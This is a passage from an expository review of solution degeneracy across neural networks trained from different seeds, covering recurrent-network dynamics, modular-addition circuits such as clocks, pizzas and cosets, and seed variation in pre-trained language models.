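To compare behaviour, Huang and colleagues tested each network on trials twice as long as those in training. (For delayed discrimination, they doubled only the delay.) If network i has loss Lᵢ on these trials and the average over N networks is L̄, the spread in behaviour is the standard deviation

σ = √[(1/N) Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)²].

Dynamics are the way a network's activity changes from one step to the next. The comparison, known as Dynamical Similarity Analysis, begins by recording a network's hidden activity on the training trials and combining each moment with the moments just before it. It then finds the matrix A that best predicts the next moment from the current one. Two networks may use different units for the same computation, so the method rotates or reflects one network's activity to match the other's as closely as possible. The distance between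 networks X and Y is

d(X, Y) = min ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spread in dynamics is the average distance over all pairs of networks.

The weight measure allows for the arbitrary order of hidden units. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, the distance between two networks' recurrent weights is

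d(W₁, W₂) = min ‖W₁ − Pᵀ W₂ P‖,

with the minimum over all possible orders. When Huang and colleagues shuffled a network's units and compared it with the original, this distance was zero, as it should be.

### Dynamics converge while weights diverge

The table shows how the 50 networks in a condition changed relative to each other as each factor increased.

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
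|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row supports the contravariance principle for dynamics but not for weights. Besides adding channels, Huang and colleagues made delayed discrimination harder by lengthening the delay and, in another experiment, by requiring the network to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. Both changes made dynamics and behaviour more alike and weights less alike. Harder versions of a chaotic prediction task had the same effects on dynamics and weights.

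A network's random initial weights already give its hidden units a variety of responses to the input. On an easy task, training may only need to combine these responses in the right proportions, which takes small changes to the weights. Researchers call this lazy learning. On a harder task, the initial responses are not enough and training has to build new ones, which is called feature learning. Huang and colleagues confirmed that the weights moved further from their initial values on harder tasks. Because each network started from a different random point, their weights also ended up further apart, even though the new responses they built were more similar.

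Huang and Rajan (2026) add a geometric explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work. A harder task requires more weights to take suitable values together, so each solution occupies a thinner slice of weight space, and the slices may lie further apart. Both explanations are still hypotheses.

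The divergence may also have a simpler explanation, because the weight distance depends on how large the weights are. Doubling all the weights in two networks doubles the distance between them without making the networks differ in any new way. The measure also counts some differences that have no effect on the output. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the sign of a unit's constant and of all its incoming and outgoing weights, except the one from the unit to itself, leaves the network's output unchanged but usually changes the distance. Dividing the distance by the size of the weights and allowing for sign changes would show how much of the divergence remains.

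### Why similar dynamics can lead to different behaviour

Harder tasks increase feature learning, but they also change what the network has to do. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues kept the task the same and divided the network's output by a number γ, adjusting the learning rate to match. A larger γ makes the hidden units change more before the output reaches its target, which increases feature learning.

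As γ increased, the networks' dynamics became more alike and their weights less alike, just as they had on harder tasks. With little feature learning, each network relies on its initial random responses, which differ across seeds. More feature learning replaces these with responses that suit the task, which are similar across seeds.

Behaviour on longer trials, however, became more varied across networks. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger feature learning fits the network too closely to the length of the training trials. In three of the four tasks, the average loss on longer trials rose along with this variation.

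Small differences in dynamics can have large effects once a trial runs past its usual length. Suppose two networks both begin with an error of 0.0001, which grows by 4% per step in the first and 5% in the second. After 100 steps, the length of a flip-flop training trial, the errors are about 0.005 and 0.013, small enough for both networks to pass. After 200 steps they are about 0.26 and 1.7, on a task where the correct output is always between −1 and 1. The comparison of dynamics covers only the training trials, where these two networks look very similar. This is another example of underspecification, like the taxi policies that drove identically until they finished the fifth job.

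Behavioural spread is measured as the standard deviation of the loss, so it is also more likely to rise when the average loss rises. If every network's loss doubles, the standard deviation doubles too, although the networks still differ in the same proportions. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would show whether stronger feature learning makes the networks' behaviour more varied relative to their average loss or only makes them all worse.

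### Size and regularisation

The result for network size is harder to reconcile with Cao and Yamins, who suggest smaller networks as another way to narrow the range of solutions. Huang and colleagues found that networks with 256 units were more alike than networks with 64 when the amount of feature learning was held constant. When they did not control for this, the widest networks trained on the flip-flop task did less feature learning and their dynamics were less alike.

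The two positions can both be true. A larger network can implement everything a smaller one can, so it has at least as many solutions, but training may find a narrower range of them.

The evidence on how network size affects weights is weaker than the evidence on how it affects dynamics. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide the distance between their weights by the number of weights, which grows faster than the distance does. Each doubling of the number of units therefore lowers this normalized distance by at least 29%, even for unrelated, untrained random networks with the kind of initial weights they used here, and without reordering the units. A fair test would compare trained networks with random ones of the same size.

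Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss to favour simpler weights. One version penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. The other favours weight matrices built from a few simple patterns. Both made the networks more alike at all three levels, though smaller weights alone would reduce the weight distance.

Huang and Rajan varied γ, network size and regularisation without changing the task's inputs or correct outputs, and all three affected how much networks trained from different seeds differed. So separately trained networks can become more alike even if the task has as many solutions as before. Huang and Rajan recommend larger networks, harder tasks or regularisation for finding mechanisms that runs share, and smaller or lazier networks for modelling differences between individuals.

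### Is a 32-channel task really harder?

A flip-flop task with 32 channels is harder than one with three by Cao and Yamins's definition, because a network that solves the larger task can also solve the smaller one by ignoring 29 channels. But the extra channels only repeat the same simple problem, whereas sorting photographs requires kinds of computation that telling shapes apart does not.

A 128-unit network also has about 43 units per channel in the small version of the task but only four in the large one. This shortage of units might make the dynamics more alike, but smaller networks were less alike, which is evidence against this explanation. The result for the longer delay is better evidence that difficulty itself matters, because a longer delay adds no channels, but it comes from only one task.

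The scale of the dynamics measure may also change with the task. Huang and colleagues split each network's activity into two halves and measured the distance between them, to show how large the measured distance is when there is no real difference. It was about a tenth of the distance between networks, so the differences between seeds are real. But in all four tasks it was smaller for the hardest version than for the easiest, by 24% to 53% at the midpoints of the published ranges. A change in the measure's scale may therefore explain part of the fall in distance between networks. Dividing the distance between networks by the distance between halves would be a simple way to check.

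A different measure of internal activity compares how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs but ignores the order of the responses. By this measure, networks did not reliably become more alike on harder tasks. Huang and colleagues argue that order matters because a recurrent network computes through changes over time. That is a good reason to prefer their measure, but the convergence then applies to only one aspect of internal activity.

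### What an average distance cannot show

None of the three measures shows how many strategies the networks use. If half the networks fail on long trials by drifting upwards and half by drifting downwards, their losses may still be equal, which would make the spread zero. The spread can also be large when all the networks use the same strategy with different precision.

Average distances have a similar problem. Suppose a fraction q of networks use one strategy and the rest use another. Networks with different strategies are a distance D apart, and networks with the same strategy are almost no distance apart. The average distance between two networks is about 2q(1 − q)D. For an even split this is D/2, which a single group of loosely similar networks could also produce. If the split changes to 90% and 10%, the average falls to 0.18D, although both strategies still exist. The fall in average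 distance on harder tasks could therefore mean that a strategy disappeared, that it became rarer, or that networks with the same strategy became more precise. Huang and colleagues leave tasks that have several distinct kinds of solution to future work.

A single average for a whole network can also hide which features every run shares and which vary. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks from different seeds to switch between four rhythms on command. The loss depended only on the frequencies in the network's average activity, so training could find any internal mechanism that produced them. In every run, the units that produced the slowest rhythm formed a distinct group. But runs differed in how much the three faster rhythms shared units, and in how the network switched between a given pair of rhythms.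 A network could switch by activating different units, by shifting the overall level of activity, or by changing the timing of its units so that some frequencies cancelled out.

### A theorem about minimal networks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the principle for feedforward networks, in which activity passes through a series of layers without returning. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear formula plus a constant gives the activity in one from the activity in the other, and strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from differences in scale.

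Weak alignment allows one network's units to be mixtures of the other's. Suppose the inputs to two units are z₁ and z₂ in network A, and z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ in network B. A linear formula converts either pair into the other. Now let each unit output its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise (a common rule called ReLU). A's outputs bend where z₁ = 0 and where z₂ = 0, while B's bend where z₁ = −z₂ and where z₁ = z₂. No linear formula can move a bend, so if the next layer uses these bends, the two networks will no longer be weakly aligned in that layer.

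The first theorem follows from this. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every unit in the first of these layers that has a real nonlinear effect on the task must match a unit in the other network. Task difficulty is defined as m, the smallest number of such units with which the layer can reach a given loss. In a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d must therefore match. For example, if the task needs at least 90 of the layer's 100 units, at least 90% of them have a match.

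A second theorem extends this backwards through the network. If two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer compared, they must be strongly aligned at every earlier layer. This requires three assumptions:

- The last layers are weakly aligned on every input in the task.
- The networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units.
- The weights do not belong to a set of exceptions. This set has zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so weights picked at random would almost never fall in it.

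Training does not pick weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi say no one has yet shown that learning avoids the exceptions. They also prove an approximate version for networks whose last layers match imperfectly, but its guarantee depends on constants that they have not calculated for real networks. They expect similar results to hold for recurrent networks, which their main theorems do not cover.

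The first assumption limits what we can conclude from the theorem about different solutions. The two shortest routes on the nine-square board begin with different moves, so the last layers of two policies that take different routes will generally not be weakly aligned, in which case the theorem does not apply. Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out different inner workings behind the same outputs, but it doesn't show that a hard task has only one set of good outputs.

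Yamins and Nayebi cite Huang and colleagues' results as support. In their view, weights can diverge while dynamics converge because networks can reorder or rescale their units, or include redundant ones, without changing the computation. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the weight measure already allows for reordering, and rescaling a tanh unit generally changes what it computes. Redundant units remain possible, since a three-channel flip-flop surely needs far fewer than 128 units. But a harder task should leave fewer redundant units, which would make the weights more alike. The size of the weights may explain the divergence better.

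### Alternatives that ordinary training does not find

If all seeds find the same solution, the task may have only one, or the training method may strongly favour one of several. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) set out to distinguish these explanations by forcing networks to differ. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find solutions made from a few simple patterns of activity.

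The networks learned three tasks: the three-channel flip-flop, remembering an angle, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. For each task, 40 networks were trained, ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights, and all 40 found essentially the same solution. In the flip-flop task, for example, the solution has eight stable patterns of activity, one for each combination of remembered values, and each pattern stays the same until the next pulse arrives.

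They then trained a new network with an added penalty:

new loss = task loss + λS,

where S measures how well a linear formula can predict the original network's activity from the new network's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before calculating S, they removed the part of the activity that directly produces the output, because two networks that solve the task have to agree on that. The direction of prediction also matters. If they had tried to predict the new network from the original, the new one could have kept the old solution and lowered its score by adding a lot of irrelevant activity. A third network received penalties for resembling either of the first two.

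The penalised networks solved the tasks differently, typically holding a memory in oscillating patterns of activity rather than a constant one. In the angle task, the activity that encoded the angle rotated throughout the delay, but the network still reported the right angle at the end.

To check that these solutions worked differently, Qian and Pehlevan changed the noise and the timing of the trials. In the angle task, one penalised network did much better than the standard ones when both the noise and the share of time spent remembering were high, but much worse when that share was low. Under conditions similar to training, the penalised networks usually did somewhat worse than the standard ones, so whether they count as equally good depends on the tolerance ε. A strict tolerance may leave only the standard solution in the Rashomon set, while a looser one would also admit the oscillating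 networks.

Agreement between 40 runs is thus poor evidence that no other solution exists. More seeds would detect rarer solutions, but any number of seeds could miss a solution that training almost never reaches.

Of Huang and colleagues' four flip-flop tasks, the one with three channels showed the most variation in dynamics. Yet all of Qian and Pehlevan's standard networks solved a very similar task with the same eight stable patterns. The variation that Huang and colleagues saw shrink on harder tasks may therefore be mostly within one type of solution.

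One could combine the two experiments by applying the similarity penalty to a series of increasingly hard tasks. If harder tasks have fewer solutions, the penalty should reduce accuracy more as difficulty increases. If it reduces accuracy no more than on easy tasks, networks trained without it probably resemble each other because of the training method. Qian and Pehlevan suggest similar experiments with networks that learn several tasks at once.

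### Reinforcement learning finds different dynamics

The preference for constant patterns may come partly from supervised learning. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks on the same decision tasks, some with reinforcement learning (PPO) and others with supervised learning. In the harder task, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue that indicates which one matters, then makes a choice after a delay. Training stopped when a network reached 95% accuracy.

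The researchers then left the signals on for much longer than usual and looked at where the activity settled. Networks trained by supervised learning almost always settled into a constant pattern, while those trained by reinforcement learning often settled into an oscillation, especially when the signals were ambiguous. Starting with a wider range of initial weights made oscillations much more common under reinforcement learning but had little effect under supervised learning.

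The task was the same, so the difference must come from the way the networks learned. The difference also suggests that the initial weights have a more lasting effect under reinforcement learning, so Huang and colleagues' results might look different for agents that learn from rewards. The evidence is limited to one family of tasks and one algorithm of each kind. The researchers believe that the oscillations help the network combine evidence, but they have not tested this by suppressing them.

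### Rats that solve the same task differently

Experiments on animals can help check whether a solution shared by all trained networks is the only one possible. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained rats on a task much like the one with two signals and a cue. On each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of clicks, each from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. A sound at the start indicated whether to judge the clicks by location or by pitch. Most rats took two to five months to learn the task and performed it well afterwards.

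A brain or network that solves the task has to give a click more influence on the decision when it is relevant than when it is not. Near the states in which it accumulates evidence, the influence of a click is approximately s · i, where the vector i describes the activity the click produces and s describes how the circuit turns that activity into a lasting change in the decision. Writing Δ for the difference between the relevant and irrelevant contexts, and a bar for the average of the two,

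Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī.

The system can therefore change how it responds to the click (Δi), how it processes the response (Δs), or both. Pagan and colleagues split Δi into a part that moves the decision immediately and a part that affects it only after a delay. Every solution covered by the theory is a mixture of the resulting three components and can be pictured as a point in a triangle, with one pure strategy at each corner.

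When the researchers trained 1,000 recurrent networks from random initial weights, the networks clustered near the corner of the triangle where only the processing changes. But the researchers could build networks by hand that solved the task from any point in the triangle. The task therefore allows a wide range of solutions, and ordinary training finds only a small part of that range.

The rats were much more varied. Recordings from seven of them showed that context changed the effect of a click almost immediately in some cases and only gradually in others. The theory predicts that this affects behaviour, because in a gradual solution a click just before the decision has little time to make a difference. The neural and behavioural measures were strongly correlated in the predicted negative direction (r = −0.73), although the researchers calculated them from different clicks. So the differences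 between rats were not just noise in the recordings.

The recordings show how quickly context takes effect, but not exactly where each rat lies in the triangle. Rats also differ in their genes, earlier experience and course of training, so variation among them is not equivalent to variation between seeds. Still, inferring the rats' strategy from the 1,000 networks would have given the wrong answer for many rats.

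## Networks that learn modular addition in different ways

An average distance between recurrent networks can show how much they differ, but not whether they use different strategies. Researchers can describe the strategies when the task is modular addition, because its mathematics is completely known, but they have disagreed about whether separately trained networks solve it in the same way. All the networks in this section were trained by supervised learning.

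Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Days of the week add modulo 7. Six days after day 3 is day 2, because 3 + 6 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. A network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1, scores every possible answer, and chooses the one with the highest score.

The disagreement is about the universality hypothesis, which is that separately trained networks learn similar features and circuits. A circuit is a group of connected units that carries out a recognisable part of the computation. If the hypothesis is true, we can learn about other networks by taking one small network apart. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions. Under strong universality, similarly trained networks all have the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share underlying principles,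 but each network carries them out in a somewhat arbitrary way.

### Adding with angles

Suppose the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51.4° apart, starting with 0 at 0°. Then 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This matches 3 + 6 modulo 7, because a full turn around the circle corresponds to adding 7.

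The steps around the circle can also be larger. At frequency k, the number n is at an angle of 360° × kn/7. At frequency 2, for example, 3 is at 308.6° and 6 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to a full turn plus 205.7°, which is the angle of 2. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 are mirror images of 3, 2 and 1, so only three frequencies are distinct.

To read off the answer to a + b, a network can give each candidate c the score cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the scores are:

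| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency is enough to identify the correct answer, 2, but only by a margin of 0.38 over the runners-up. Using all three frequencies raises the margin to 3.5, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at the others.

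The three frequency columns contain the same numbers in a different order. When p is prime, multiplying every number by k only relabels the numbers and preserves addition, because k(a + b) = ka + kb. This task symmetry turns a network that uses one frequency into an equally good network that uses another. If the initial weights for every number come from the same distribution, each frequency is equally likely. Arithmetic therefore determines the (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies, and the seed determines which of them the network uses.

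He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the seed makes this choice in networks with 512 hidden units and p = 23. A unit's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. Training amplifies all of them, but the fastest to grow is the one that starts out strong and whose waves in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are already well aligned. It soon dominates the unit. (The proof is for a simplified network with very small initial weights.)

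The 512 units covered all 11 frequencies. If each unit is equally likely to have any frequency, the chance that no unit has a given frequency is less than 1 in 10²¹. The seed therefore determines which frequency each unit has, but the network as a whole covers the same 11 frequencies every time.

### The first circuit

In other kinds of network, only a few frequencies remain after training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113. The network soon got these sums right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed success on new examples is called grokking.

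The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It combined the two inputs with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y,

where x and y are the angles of the two numbers. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. This is strong evidence that the network computed its answers from those five.

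The same method appeared in networks with other depths and prime moduli. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities. But Chughtai and colleagues found that the frequencies networks use change with the seed.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer can do this with attention, which mixes information from different inputs in proportions that it calculates from the inputs. The researchers compared a standard transformer with one whose proportions were fixed, training both on addition modulo 59.

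The fixed version used another method, the pizza. It averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. The direction of the midpoint from the centre indicates the answer, much as a topping's direction indicates which slice of a pizza it is on. With w = 360° × k/p, the score of answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. On the seven-number circle, 4 and 5 are neighbours at frequency 1, and their midpoint is 0.90 from the centre. The numbers 3 and 6 have the same sum but are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre and the signal is a quarter as strong. Because 3 and 6 are neighbours at frequency 2, adding that frequency makes up for the weak signal.

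The trained networks behaved as these formulas predict. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the standard network got 100%. For single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

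Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Networks with more attention learned the clock method and those with less learned the pizza method, with a sharp boundary that moved when the networks were wider. Which method a network learns therefore seems to depend mostly on its design, while the frequencies it uses depend on the seed.

### Shuffling five cards

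Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose rule for combining any two members meets certain conditions. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, in which you combine two shuffles by doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, including the card shuffles, to find out whether the clock was a special case of a more general method.

In their account, the network represents each of the two shuffles as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Mathematicians have listed all the basic matrix systems for the five-card group, called irreducible representations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one system per frequency, so the clock fits this account.

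Across 50 seeds on the five-card task, networks usually learned two of the six useful systems, but the number, choice and order varied. Networks were also more likely to learn some systems than others, because no relabelling turns a system of small matrices into one of large matrices. The two most common were a system that records only whether a shuffle is even or odd and a "standard" system of four-by-four matrices. No network learned the system with the largest matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results supported weak but not strong universality.

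Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the five-card experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found units that sort shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized classes defined by a smaller group within the full group of shuffles. For example, all shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 2 form a coset.

One such unit helps to test whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. It assigns the first shuffle a number based on where it puts that card, and the second a number based on which place's card it moves to place 1. The numbers cancel only if the two places match. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing places, and the 25 tests together identify the combined shuffle, so the network doesn't have to multiply matrices. Every network had at least two units that tracked whether shuffles were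 even or odd, while other units used cosets of various smaller groups.

Some of the evidence fits both accounts. Apart from a constant, any quantity that depends only on where a shuffle puts the card in place 5 belongs to the standard matrix system. A network that uses these cosets will therefore have the standard system in its weights, whether or not it multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found that system in the weights. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later described another candidate, the ρ-set circuit.

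### One algorithm for all of them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are all versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number in both.

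A prime modulus has no factors besides 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle at a given frequency. Modulo 7, for example, the number 2 and its nearest neighbours are {1, 2, 3} at frequency 1, {5, 2, 6} at frequency 2 and {4, 2, 0} at frequency 3. Only 2 is in all three sets. The proposed algorithm picks a few random frequencies, uses units that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and adds up their outputs.

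The researchers also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. For modulus n, suppose that m random frequencies contribute equally to the scores. The correct answer then leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability of at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a lead of about 0.16m with probability one half, this simplifies to m > ln n. With n = 113, ln n is about 4.7, close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. The derivation uses approximations, so it is only a rough guide, but in networks trained on moduli from 3 to 4,999, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

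Two other results support the account. In most networks, the researchers could replace the units with fitted waves without losing accuracy. When they trained 5,000 networks on addition modulo 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66, which give exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues also traced an apparent exception to how researchers had plotted the networks. Zhong and colleagues had found clear circles in only 34% of their one-layer transformers and lines or more complicated curves in the rest, which made the networks seem to use different solutions. A plot shows a circle when both of its axes come from the same frequency, and these other shapes when the axes come from different frequencies.

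### When agreement becomes trivial

When the modulus had factors, networks often learned only one frequency with exact cosets, along with several without them. McCracken and colleagues had first expected networks to use exact cosets in every such case. After seeing this result, they widened the definition to cover both kinds of frequency.

The wider definition is very easy to satisfy. The paper acknowledges that any unit that follows a wave will respond to an approximate coset. A cosine is positive on one unbroken half of the circle, so the numbers that activate the unit are always neighbours. The definition also doesn't limit the size of the set, so the whole circle counts. If we already know that the units follow waves, we learn nothing new from their responding to approximate cosets.

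The waves are a real discovery, and their appearance across runs is evidence about the task. He et al. trained their main networks on all 529 sums modulo 23, so a memorised table would have earned a perfect score, but the units still learned waves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that neural collapse, a well-known theory of classifiers, predicts that the answers will spread out over p − 1 dimensions. The seven studies it cites found a two-dimensional circle instead.

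The predicted number of frequencies is also wrong for some networks. A network with one hidden layer that receives each number as a separate input, as in He and colleagues' experiments, learns about n/2 frequencies instead of a number close to ln n. McCracken and colleagues limit the prediction to networks that have more layers or that learn their own representation of the inputs, and they don't know why these need fewer frequencies. If the logarithmic count is part of the algorithm's definition, some successful networks don't use the algorithm. Removing the count from the definition would include those networks but lose the algorithm's clearest prediction. The count also can't distinguish cosets from clocks, because its calculation starts from the clock's formula.

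The more a claim about all successful networks says, the easier it is to find evidence against it:

| What all successful networks are said to share | What would count against it | Has anyone found this? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | A wrong answer | No, by definition |
| Units that follow waves | An accurate network that needs units of another kind | Not in the ordinary training runs described here |
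| About ln n frequencies | A count that grows in proportion to n | Yes, in some one-layer networks |
| The same frequencies | Different frequencies from different seeds | Yes, in networks that use only a few |

McCracken and colleagues predict that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets, but the evidence so far comes from modular addition and card shuffles. Other groups would provide a stronger test, but the prediction would be informative only if someone limited the size of an approximate coset before training the networks. An accurate network whose units responded to scattered members of the group would then count against the prediction.

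### The clock and the pizza compared again

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), that trained networks do not use the clock at all. They examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as typical examples and grouped the units by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a disc of midpoints, as in the pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with standard attention and those with fixed attention gave nearly the same result, although a statistical test could still distinguish the two kinds.

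This does not explain an earlier measurement by Zhong and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between a and b, and found 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. If both networks start from a disc, the difference must come from later steps or from how they combine frequencies. Whether the networks use different algorithms depends on whether the description of an algorithm includes those steps.

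Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side. In these, the inputs to each group formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. They count the torus and the disc as one class because a linear formula converts the torus into the disc. But such a formula exists whenever each unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b at the same frequency, so this agreement also follows from the waves. Treating the two shapes as one class also obscures a practical difference. With a disc, pairs of nearly opposite numbers produce a weak signal, while with a torus the signal is about equally strong for all pairs.

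### Choosing a level of description

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They define equivalence relative to a chosen level of description because they found that definitions without one have absurd consequences.

They tested a method based on this idea on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 versions of each. A score of 0 means internal activity always distinguishes two sets of networks, and 1 means it never does. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Sorting upwards and sorting downwards can therefore count as one algorithm or two, depending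 on how much detail matters.

How much detail an interpretation needs depends on its purpose. A researcher predicting whether a network will get unfamiliar sums right mainly needs to know whether it uses waves or has memorised its training examples, but one who wants to disable its ability to add needs to know its frequencies. Suppose two networks each use five of the 56 frequencies modulo 113, and every set of five is equally likely. The networks have a 61% chance of sharing no frequencies, in which case removing the first network's frequencies from the second would do it no harm. The researcher could find the second network's frequencies with the same method, but would have to apply it again.

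## Language models pre-trained from different seeds

Researchers can describe nearly everything that a small network for modular addition has learned. A language model learns far too much for that, so comparisons between seeds have to focus on something narrower, such as test scores, a single ability or one kind of component. All the models in this section were trained with supervised learning.

### A language model as a policy

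A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy.

Pre-training, the first stage of training, raises the probability the model assigns to each token in a huge collection of text, given the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning, with human writers in place of the taxi expert. The text is fixed in advance, so the cascading effect seen in the Breakout runs does not occur.

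Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. It then adds information from those tokens, mixed in those proportions, to the token's residual stream. One head might put nearly all its weight on the preceding token, and another on an earlier occurrence of the same word. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern.

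### Fifty runs at five sizes

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 new models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each run processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the program packed documents into batches, so the results cannot separate these two effects.

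Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, although on four of the eight tests no size did better than guessing. Their individual answers varied more. The researchers compared each seed's answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of questions on which the two models agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a test has four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of the questions. They disagree on more than a third, even though their total scores are close.

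Agreement was highest around step 1,000, at about 0.7, when the models had barely begun to give non-random answers. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models started with the same wrong default answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar rise and fall in agreement using a finer measure, the average difference between two seeds' probabilities for the next token. The seeds' predictions converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster late in training, and smaller ones never reconverged. Predictions also converged more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare tokens and content words. One likely reason for the early agreement is that models first learn how common each token is, which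 is the same for every seed, and only later learn to use the context.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information such as parts of speech and sentiment from each model's internal activity. The results were similar across seeds. Because each model had its own probes, the results show that every model's activity contains the information, but they don't show whether the models store it in the same form.

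Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, were outliers. Their loss spiked during training and they ended with unusually low accuracy, so a comparison of equally good models has to leave them out. The researchers divided each run into stages using statistics of its weights. Normal runs went through the stages in order, but the two outliers left one stage early and later fell back to a previous one. These departures began long before their test scores dropped. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final score reliably, which is too late to save much computing.

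Both outliers had 410 million parameters, but this is only weak evidence that larger models are less stable. If outliers were equally likely at every size, two of them would be the same size 18% of the time.

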